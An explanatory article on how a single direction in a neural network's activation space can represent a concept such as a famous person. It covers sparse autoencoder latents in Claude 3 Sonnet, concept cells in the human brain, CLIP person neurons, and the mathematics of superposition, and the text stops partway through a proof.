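# How a single direction in a neural network's activation space can represent a whole concept, such as a famous person

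## What are a direction and a feature in a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the field rests on the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The concept can be as simple as "this text is in German" or as complex as a particular person. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports directions for Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher and the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model from the AI company Anthropic.

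### From text to activation vectors

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers that it learned in training. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens (only earlier ones, in models that generate text), and the feed-forward part processes each token separately.

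Neither part replaces the list. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for one layer roughly like this:

list after the layer = list before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

At any layer, a token's list of numbers equals its starting list plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation vector. The activation space is the set of all activation vectors that could occur there, with one dimension for each number in the list.

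The lists are long. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 96 layers and a residual stream of 12,288 numbers per token. Its feed-forward parts expand each list to four times that width, 49,152 numbers, then shrink it back. Later models can be narrower. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Solar Open has 102.6 billion weights, 48 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, a third of GPT-3's width.

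### Directions, lengths and angles

Vector arithmetic works the same way in 12,288 dimensions as in three. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A direction is a vector with its length ignored, conventionally written as a vector of length 1. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. Dividing the inner product by the product of the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

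Take a toy network with three numbers per token. Suppose it uses the direction a = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) for Einstein and b = (1/3, 2/3, −2/3) for German text. Both have length 1, and their inner product is (2 + 2 − 4)/9 = 0, so they stand at right angles. A token in a German article on Einstein might carry 6 units of the first and 3 of the second:

6a + 3b = (4, 2, 4) + (1, 2, −2) = (5, 4, 2)

The inner product of the vector (5, 4, 2) with a gives the amount of Einstein in it, which is (10 + 4 + 4)/3 = 6. The inner product with b is (5 + 8 − 4)/3 = 3. These are exactly the amounts used to build the vector. The vector's length is about 6.7, so its cosine with the Einstein direction is about 0.89.

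If the German component rises from 3 to 9, the vector becomes (7, 8, −2). All three coordinates have changed and one has switched sign, but the inner product with a is still 6. We would learn very little about Einstein from a single coordinate, because both concepts affect every coordinate. This is a distributed representation, an idea that Geoffrey Hinton and others were already discussing in 1986.

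In the residual stream there is a further reason not to read the coordinates one at a time. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out the individual axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same outputs from entirely different lists of numbers. (The wide hidden layer in the feed-forward part is different. It applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, which gives its axes a special status.)

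### The linear representation hypothesis

The toy network was built on an assumption, namely that activation vectors are sums of concept directions. For real networks this assumption goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it as

f(x) = z1(x)a1 + z2(x)a2 + ... + zM(x)aM

Here x is the input text, f(x) is the vector that the model computes from it, and M is the total number of features. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, though researchers disagree about how to define it more precisely. Each of the directions a1 to aM stands for one feature, and z1(x) is the strength of the first feature in the text. Peng and colleagues require these strengths to be sparse, meaning that almost all of them are zero for a given text. In one of their examples, the headline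 "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" should have nonzero strengths for tennis, Novak Djokovic, Rafael Nadal, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory, and zero for almost everything else.

The formula's key assumption is that each feature keeps the same direction in every text, while its strength varies. If the network represented Einstein with one direction in physics articles and an unrelated one in jokes, these would count as two features in the formula, and there would be no single "Einstein direction."

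The earliest well-known evidence came from vectors for single words. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such patterns don't always hold. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of these analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of the "some". The survey recommends making each claim about a named model,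 layer, feature and set of texts, which is roughly the scope of the claim about the Einstein direction.

In the formula, M can be far larger than the number of dimensions. The superposition hypothesis says that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, a small error in the reading of one feature whenever another feature with an overlapping direction is active.

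### How researchers find a direction

The formula depends on the directions existing, but researchers don't know in advance what they are. They can try to find them by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, on a large collection of activation vectors, without specifying which concepts to look for. The result is a dictionary with many more entries than the space has dimensions. Each entry is called a latent and has two vectors, one in the encoder and one in the decoder.

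The encoder decides how active each latent is. For an activation vector x it computes

f = max(0, e · x + c)

where e is the latent's encoder vector, e · x is the inner product and c is a learned constant. If the sum comes out negative, the latent is off. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each latent's activation by its decoder direction and adding everything up:

x̂ = c0 + f1d1 + f2d2 + ... + fFdF

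Apart from the constant c0, this has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with activations replacing strengths and decoder directions replacing feature directions.

Good reconstruction alone would not be enough. With more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum, most of which use a great many entries at once and mean nothing to a human reader. Training therefore minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

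|x − x̂|² + λ(f1|d1| + f2|d2| + ... + fF|dF|)

The bars stand for length, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An SAE can keep this total low only if it reconstructs each vector from few latents. The penalty includes the lengths |d1|, |d2| and so on because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dictionaries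 are approximate, but many of the live latents are easy to interpret. For example, latent 1,456,596 in the 4-million-latent dictionary is active on passages about Albert Einstein. A person direction is a dictionary direction that is active mainly when one particular person is the subject.

The same team also checked whether the SAE's latents simply matched individual numbers inside the model. For 82% of the latents they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron (one number in the hidden feed-forward layers) in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. The latents also didn't correlate strongly with any single coordinate of the residual stream. This is what we would expect from the toy example.

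### Probes and steering

To build a probe, a researcher first picks a property, then collects activation vectors from texts with and without it and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it is a vector p whose inner product with the activation vector should match the property's value. The result can depend a good deal on how the researcher defines the property. Lee and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the pieces of the player to move from the opponent's.

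The best vector for reading a feature may differ from the one the model uses to write it. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" have a cosine of 0.6. If a text is happy but has no cat in it, the inner product with the cat direction will still register 0.6 units of cat for every unit of happiness. A probe at right angles to "happy", rescaled so that it still gives 1 for a unit of cat, avoids this error. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the general point that each probe vector should be nearly at right angles to the *other* features' representation vectors. The difference between reading and writing is also why a latent has separate encoder and decoder vectors. The latent's "direction" normally means its decoder vector.

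A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the rest of the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention such as steering, which adds or amplifies a direction in the activations while the model runs to see how the output changes. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes in a way that fits the label, but weaker evidence about ordinary operation, because the latent never gets near that value on ordinary text.

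### The person direction and the entity vector

Two different objects go by phrases like "the model's representation of Einstein", and confusing them causes a lot of trouble. One is the person direction, the single decoder direction from the dictionary. The other is the entity vector, which is the whole activation vector at the last token of his name. (The last token is the natural place to look because attention reaches only backwards, so earlier tokens come before the name is complete.) If the SAE's account is right, then

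entity vector = strength × Einstein direction + other active directions + a remainder that the SAE misses

Within one dictionary, the person direction is the same for every text, while the entity vector varies with the layer and the sentence. For example, the name "Albert Einstein" yields different entity vectors after "the young patent clerk" and after "a marble bust of", because the earlier words affect the vector. The person direction also covers more than the name. Templeton and colleagues report that their latents for famous people are also active on descriptions of those people and on relevant historical context.

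Their data show some of what else such a vector can contain, though for a bridge rather than a person. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent was the one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The next most active were latents for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. By analogy, the entity vector for Einstein probably contains something about surnames and something about physicists as well as the person direction, though this is a guess from a single example. If a probe can read Einstein's profession from his entity vector, it may well be reading one of those other directions instead of the person direction.

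By itself, the direction for Albert Einstein is only a long list of numbers, though people routinely describe it as containing him. Nobody can point to the numbers that hold his birth year or the theory of relativity. If we rotated the activation space and adjusted the weights to match, every number could change while the model still wrote exactly the same sentences about him.

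## What shows that one direction can stand for one person?

Saying that a direction stands for Albert Einstein amounts to four claims. The direction is active when the input is about Einstein (sensitivity) and only then (specificity). His name, a description of him, a Greek encyclopedia entry and a photograph all activate the same direction (invariance). The direction also affects what the model does next in a way related to Einstein.

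Specificity and sensitivity are easy to confuse. Suppose a collection of a million passages includes 1,000 about Einstein. A latent that is active on 500 of those and nothing else is perfectly specific, but it misses half the passages about Einstein. A latent that is active on all 1,000 and also on 4,000 passages about other physicists is perfectly sensitive, but 80% of the passages that activate it are about someone else. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. This is a reasonable check on specificity but a very poor one on sensitivity, because those texts never include the passages about Einstein on which the latent is inactive.

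Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, similarly argue that for a set of features to be useful, people should be able to describe when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, and the two descriptions should agree. SAE training doesn't reward a latent for having sensible effects on the output, so effects that match the label are fairly independent evidence for it.

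### Single cells for single people

Neuroscientists had already studied this question in the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) worked with eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers quickly identified which pictures had triggered a response. For each of those, they later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same celebrity, landmark, animal or object.

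The researchers recorded from 993 units, where a unit is one cell or a small group of cells whose signals the electrode can't separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and these responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures. Of the 132, 51 responded consistently to different views of the same subject, and for 38 of those 51, the subject was a person.

One unit in a patient's hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures in the session. It fired about five times in the 300 milliseconds after recognition began, against a baseline close to zero. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman (but not of other people in the costume) and her written name. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple,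 which the patient mistook for the Opera House. Its response therefore matched what the patient thought the picture showed.

This is good evidence for specificity and, in a few cases, for invariance, but only eight of the 132 units responded to both a subject and its written name. The Aniston unit, the most famous case, is an exception to sensitivity because it did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. The researchers recorded from the cells without stimulating them, so the study can't show what the cells cause.

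According to the science magazine Nautilus, Quian Quiroga later called these "concept cells". The magazine also describes evidence that the Aniston cell represented Rachel, her character in the series *Friends*, rather than Aniston herself. The 2005 paper warns against the idea of one cell for one person. Eight of the 51 consistent units responded to two different subjects. Also, if only one subject in the world could activate a given cell, the researchers would have had a tiny chance of finding that subject with about 90 pictures in half an hour. They found so many matches that each cell probably responds to several things, most of which were not among the pictures.

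### Person neurons in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match images with their captions. They looked at neurons in the last convolutional layer on the image side of four CLIP models. Some of these neurons responded to particular people or characters, including Lady Gaga, Jesus, Hitler and Spider-Man. The Spider-Man neuron responded to photographs of the costume, comic drawings and images of the word "spider". Each neuron also defines a direction, the one along its own axis.

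Goh and colleagues ran their most careful test on a Donald Trump neuron. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90% of the images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images that activated it less strongly included people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed its activation below zero. The researchers compare person neurons to a landscape of associations in which the person is the highest peak. In this view, whether the neuron is specific to Trump depends on how strongly it must activate to count as active.

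OpenAI's announcement of the work also gives some causal evidence. It describes a finance neuron that is active both for piggy banks and for the string "$$$". By adding text to a picture of a dog to activate this neuron, the researchers could get CLIP to classify the dog as a piggy bank. The added text is bound to change many neurons at once, so this is a weaker test than changing one number inside the network.

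Most people have no neuron of their own in CLIP. Goh and colleagues report that the layer in their main model has about 2,560 neurons, which also have to represent colours, emotions, brands, countries and much else. Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every model they examined. They suspect that Hillary Clinton would have had one as well if OpenAI had collected the training images in 2016 instead of 2019. CLIP represents other people with combinations of neurons, often related ones. For example, the Trump neuron contributes to the representation of Pence.

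OpenAI's work on CLIP shows a limit of looking at single neurons. CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They also couldn't break the city down into neat parts like "California" and "city". They guessed that the information lay along a direction or some more complicated shape. A fixed combination of neurons is a direction that doesn't line up with any one neuron's axis, and sparse autoencoders are designed to find such directions.

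### The people in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries

Besides the latents for Einstein, Feynman and Thatcher, Templeton and colleagues found latents for Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin in the 4-million-latent dictionary. Even the smallest dictionary has a latent for the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

For each latent, the paper includes short extracts from the 20 texts that activate it most. Some suggest that the latent tracks the person and not just the name. One extract for Earhart describes a disappearance during an attempt to fly around the world in 1937, and in one for Thatcher, someone recalls watching her enter Downing Street. The name may well have appeared a little earlier in these texts, but the extracts are about the women's lives.

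The case for Einstein is weaker. The extracts shown for him mention a biography, his thought experiments, a documentary about his brain, a book that also covers Heisenberg, and an article on science and nationalism. All five contain the word "Einstein", so a detector for the surname would have picked them out just as well. Testing the direction on other passages would help to settle the matter. If it stands for the physicist, it should be active on passages about the patent clerk in Bern that never name him, and inactive on passages about another Einstein, such as the musicologist Alfred Einstein.

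Some directions are active on famous names without representing any one person. One published example has a label that covers sports figures, entertainers and notable events, and it activates most strongly on texts that mention Michael Jordan, LeBron James, Tom Brady, Beyoncé and others. If we had looked only at passages about Jordan, we could easily have mistaken it for a Michael Jordan direction.

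### Specificity and weak activations

Templeton and colleagues tested the specificity of four latents, labelled Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. They took roughly 1,000 activations of each latent from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, score how well the text behind each activation fitted the label. The texts with strong activations all fitted very well, and the scores dropped as the activations got weaker.

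The researchers chose these four latents because their labels were simple, and none of them represents a person. The evidence that the person latents are specific therefore comes from the extracts and from analogy with the bridge. The researchers also ran the same test on randomly chosen latents, which were significantly more specific than neurons from the previous layer. This makes it less likely that the four were lucky picks, although a comparison with neurons is a weak test.

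What should we make of the weak activations? The Golden Gate Bridge latent is slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks, on similar bridges and on monuments elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The model may use the size of the activation to express how confident it is that the concept is present.
- The latent may represent central examples strongly and related ones weakly.
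- The SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features cleanly.
- Directions that aren't quite at right angles may interfere with one another inside the model itself.
- The label may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows up only at low values.

Weak activity may mean "something like the Golden Gate Bridge", in which case it is part of what the direction represents, and the direction resembles CLIP's Trump neuron. It may instead be interference from overlapping directions, which we should ignore. The two are hard to tell apart from examples, because interference would also produce weak activity mainly on related places. The closest directions to the bridge's in the dictionary include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further off.

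Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding very small activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. This suggests that at least the faintest activations contribute little to the reconstruction. Some weak activity of the Einstein latent on text about Niels Bohr or Princeton would therefore not be strong evidence against the latent standing for Einstein, but strong activity there would be.

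### Sensitivity and the form of the mention

Sensitivity was harder to measure, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring it would require an unbiased sample of all the ways a text can be about a subject, and nobody has a good way to generate one. The label can also be broader than the latent. For example, if the Einstein latent represents only Einstein as a physicist, it would stay inactive on a passage about his violin playing, and we would record a failure of sensitivity even though the mistake was in our label.

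A basic check used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, with any English in parentheses removed. In every sentence, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in the dictionary.

The latent is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE learned only from text. Some latents are active on almost any image, so the researchers filtered them out by discarding those that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining latents, the one for the bridge was the most active. Two others were for places and phone numbers in San Francisco.

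This is impressive evidence for invariance. Nothing in the SAE's training indicated that a Greek sentence and a photograph had anything in common, so the model itself must map them to nearby places in its activation space. The evidence for sensitivity is thin, because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about the easiest case. It names the subject in full and has no other topic. A harder test would be a passing mention, a nickname or a "he" three sentences after the name, all of which are very common in writing about people.

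### Causal tests

Steering needs a precise recipe if its results are to mean anything. Templeton and colleagues split each activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the error that the SAE leaves over. They changed the activation of one latent in the reconstruction, kept the error as it was and let the later layers run on the result. If the latent's activation is f, its decoder direction is d and the researcher wants the value v instead, the new vector is

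x′ = x + (v − f)d

When the latent is inactive, f is zero, so the operation just adds v units of the direction. They applied the operation at every token of the text.

Besides the Golden Gate Bridge case, Templeton and colleagues held the transit infrastructure latent at five times its maximum, and Claude 3 Sonnet mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Interesting effects usually required values outside the normal range, and the researchers suspect this is because related latents normally become active together, while steering changes only one of them. If they are right, raising the Einstein latent alone puts the model in a state that no ordinary text about Einstein produces.

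The exact direction seems to matter for steering. In seven cases where steering with a latent had succeeded, the researchers built a comparison vector by averaging the activation vectors of one or two texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. The comparison vector did about as well in two cases and failed in five. However, the researchers tuned the strength of these vectors by hand and would probably have got better ones from more examples.

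The study's most useful causal evidence about people comes from a test involving Kobe Bryant. Claude 3 Sonnet was given the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" to complete. The right answer is Sacramento, and the model's most likely alternative was Albany. The researchers ablated each active latent in turn, setting it to zero, and measured how much this changed the likelihood of Sacramento relative to Albany. The five latents with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

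They then asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, and the answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect, as expected, because the question no longer depends on geography.

In one respect this is better evidence than the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, which forced a latent to an unnatural value. The Bryant latent was active at its ordinary strength in an ordinary sentence, and the answer depended on it. But Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With some other prompts, the latents that mattered most just represented the input or the coming output, and no intermediate steps were visible.

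The ablations also complicate their argument about weak activations. They worry less about low specificity at low values because, they say, the largest activations affect behaviour most. Yet across the latents active on the Bryant prompt and another they examined, the correlation between how active a latent was and how much removing it mattered was only 0.12. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the Bryant prompt, and the California latent was 97th. A *given* latent may still matter more when it is more active. But we can't dismiss a latent as unimportant because others on the same text are more active, and that includes the Einstein latent in a sentence that mentions him only in passing.

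### Which people get a latent of their own

The examples so far are people almost everyone has heard of. To find out whether a dictionary also covers less famous people, Templeton and colleagues gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a human judged whether any description singled out the subject. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass. So a latent can count as Feynman's and still be active for other physicists of his era.

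Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but not all of them. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest dictionary.

How often a concept came up in the training data largely determined whether it had one. The researchers checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 of each. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That gives roughly these thresholds:

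| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | about once per million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about once per 12 million tokens |

People weren't among the four categories, but the threshold was similar in each of them, so it probably holds roughly for people too. That would explain why Einstein and Lincoln have their own latents in a dictionary of 4 million. Nearly everyone who has appeared in print is mentioned far less often than Einstein, and someone whose name comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents before getting their own latent.

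The data don't show that the model has directions only for celebrities. The SAEs learned from text very similar to the model's own training data, so a name that is rare in one is rare in the other. A missing latent could therefore mean that the model lacks the direction or that the SAE never learned it. The London boroughs suggest that the SAE often misses directions that the model has, and Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that their dictionaries are orders of magnitude too small, even for the single layer they studied in a model from March 2024.

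A model can also represent someone without a dedicated direction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Similarly, a model could represent a minor physicist with a combination of directions for a field, a country and a decade, much as CLIP represents most people with combinations of neurons.

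## How can millions of directions fit in one space?

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents, but the layers of large language models have only thousands of dimensions. In a space with d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to one another. For GPT-3, that limit is 12,288, far too few for every person, place and subject that a model can write about. In superposition, directions can overlap slightly, which leaves plenty of room for more of them, but reading one correctly while hundreds of others are active is much harder than fitting them in.

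### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

The cosine between a random unit vector in d dimensions and any axis is the vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. The same is true of any two random directions, because we can rotate the space so that one of them lies along an axis. In three dimensions the typical cosine is 0.58. In 12,288 dimensions it is 0.009, which puts the two directions about half a degree away from a right angle.

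Cosines much larger than this are rare. For random vectors whose coordinates are all 1/√d or −1/√d, Garg and colleagues show that the chance of a cosine above ε or below −ε is at most

2 · exp(−dε²/2)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. A set of M directions has about M²/2 pairs, so the chance that even one pair breaks the limit is at most M² · exp(−dε²/2). This is below 1 whenever

M < exp(dε²/4)

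If a random choice of M directions has any chance of success, then at least one successful set exists. This gives the following counts for Solar Open's width and GPT-3's:

| Largest cosine allowed | Smallest angle | Directions at width 4,096 | Directions at width 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 13 | 2,200 |
| 0.07 | 86.0° | 150 | 3.4 million |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 28,000 | 2 × 10^13 |

The number of directions that can fit grows exponentially with the width, which is the usual argument for superposition. But it also depends heavily on ε, the limit on overlap. Halving ε divides the exponent by four, which reduces the count to its fourth root. At GPT-3's width, this cuts the count from 20 trillion directions to about 2,200, fewer than the space's 12,288 axes. Raising ε from 0.067 to 0.082 increases the count from a million to a billion. So a claim that a model has room for some huge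 number of features is hard to interpret unless we know how much overlap the model can tolerate.

The counts are low because the directions are chosen at random. A set of 12,288 random directions has about 75 million pairs, and a few of those will have unusually large cosines by chance. A careful arrangement can avoid this. For example, we can keep the 12,288 axes and add another 12,288 vectors whose coordinates are all 1/√d or −1/√d, with signs chosen to make the new vectors perpendicular to one another. Every new vector has a cosine of 0.009 or −0.009 with every axis, so we now have 24,576 directions with no cosine above 0.009 in absolute value.

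*The core of a Grassmannian frame* (2022) describes larger families of this kind, known as mutually unbiased bases. When the width d is a power of 4, mathematicians can construct d/2 + 1 such bases. At a width of 4,096, this gives 2,049 bases, or 8.4 million directions, no two of which have a cosine above 0.016. The random argument guarantees only 13 directions at that width, even if cosines can be as high as 0.05.

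The largest cosine also has a lower limit, called the Welch bound. Among M unit vectors in d dimensions, some pair must have a cosine (ignoring its sign) of at least √((M − d)/(d(M − 1))). For a million directions at GPT-3's width, this is about 0.009, so the best possible arrangement has a largest cosine between 0.009 and 0.067. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) explains that the exact optimum is closely related to sphere packing, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions. At a width of 768 and a cosine limit of 0.1, the random argument guarantees about 7 directions, and a simple bound based on surface area allows up to 10^134. Luisto's simulations suggest that the achievable number is between a thousand and a hundred thousand.

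### Interference between active features

*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses five features in a plane to illustrate interference. Their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31. If two neighbours are active at strength 1, the inner product of their sum with either direction is 1.31 instead of 1.

In a wide layer each overlap is much smaller, but there are many more of them. Suppose a model of GPT-3's width has a million features with random directions, and that 300 are active at strength 1 on some token. (Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs averaged slightly fewer active latents than that.) Einstein isn't one of the 300. The inner product with his direction is then a sum of 300 small cosines, some positive and some negative. They partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of their number:

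√(300/12,288) ≈ 0.16

Suppose the next layer treats Einstein as present whenever this reading exceeds 0.5. When he is absent, the noise must be 3.2 times its typical size to produce such a reading, which has a probability of about 0.07%. For Einstein alone this may be tolerable, since he would wrongly appear on about one token in 1,500. But the same probability applies to each of the nearly one million other inactive features, so about 700 of them would wrongly appear on a typical token, more than twice the number of features actually present. The noise would also hide one of the 300 active features, but only on about one token in five.

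Placing the directions carefully instead of randomly would barely reduce the average noise, though it can shrink the largest overlap a great deal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of directions. For a million random directions at this width, the sum is only about 1% above that bound.

### Sparsity, thresholds and trained readers

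Sparsity matters most. With 100 active features instead of 300, the typical noise falls from 0.16 to 0.09, and the same threshold gives a false report on only about one token in 70. Width has a similarly steep effect. With 300 active features but only 4,096 dimensions, there would be about 32,000 false reports on each token.

A network can also raise the threshold. The usual activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron subtracts 0.7 from its reading before the ReLU (a bias of −0.7), it outputs zero for any reading below 0.7. In our example, this cuts the false reports from 700 to about 4 but misses about 8 of the 300 active features. Real features vary in strength, though, and a high threshold would remove many of the weak ones, perhaps including Einstein when a text mentions him only in passing.

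In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks learn to use superposition without being designed to. In one experiment, a small network had to compress 20 feature values into 5 numbers and reconstruct them. Some features counted more than others towards the training error. Without a ReLU at the end, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were active most of the time. As the researchers made the features active less often, the network with the ReLU began to store more than five of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

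At first the network placed these features in opposite pairs. Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which two features share a single number h:

h = f1 − f2

The network recovers the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). This is exact unless both features are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000. The expected total squared error is then 0.0002, compared with 0.01 if the network stores one feature exactly and always outputs 0 for the other. The ReLU is essential because a linear decoder can explain at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this non-linear superposition, meaning that some decoder can recover the feature accurately enough, but no linear one can.

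When two opposite features are active at equal strength, they cancel, and the network produces the same vector as when neither is active. No method of reading the vector, however sophisticated, can tell these cases apart. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far results from their toy models carry over to real networks. Their experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that the Einstein direction in Claude 3 Sonnet arose this way.

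Training can also adjust the vector that reads each feature. If all million features were independent and equally common, this would achieve very little. By a bound that Shi and colleagues give, even the best linear readers would leave about 99% of the features' variance unexplained, because noise on the many inactive features would swamp everything else. (A threshold does far better because it discards most of that noise.)

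Real features aren't independent. A text about Einstein is far more likely to mention Bohr or Princeton than goalkeeping, so the reader for Einstein can work much better if it is at right angles to the directions for Bohr and Princeton, even if it then overlaps more with goalkeeping. Sometimes overlap is useful. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because each is evidence for the other. The same overlap could cause errors on a text about Christmas in July.

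### How many dimensions does reliable reading need?

Mathematicians had studied a version of this problem long before language models, under the name of compressed sensing. The task is to recover a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, from a much smaller number of measurements. If at most k of M features are active, and the directions are well chosen, a width of roughly

k · log(M/k)

is enough to recover every feature's strength exactly. The standard method considers all the combinations of strengths that would produce the given activation vector and picks the one with the smallest total strength. A simpler method finds the feature that fits best, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what is left. Both methods are non-linear, because the estimate for one feature depends on what else seems to be present.

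A neuron in the next layer computes only one inner product with fixed weights, adds a bias and applies its activation function, so it can't run such a search. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation is the weighted sum in the original hypothesis. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a fixed probe vector whose inner product with the activation vector gives the feature's strength to within an error ε. Garg and colleagues prove that a width of roughly k² · log M is enough for this to work with every combination of k active features, and that a width of roughly (k²/log k) · log(M/k) is necessary.

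The proof that a width of k² · log M is enough uses the earlier random directions. If every pair of directions has a cosine below ε/k, then k active features can add at most k · ε/k = ε to any reading. Replacing ε with ε/k in the counting formula gives a width of 4k² · ln(M)/ε², with k squared because the cosine is squared in the exponent.

The other direction is harder, since the probes may differ from the feature directions:

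1. Make a table with M rows and M columns, in which each entry is the inner product of one feature's probe with another feature's direction. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature.
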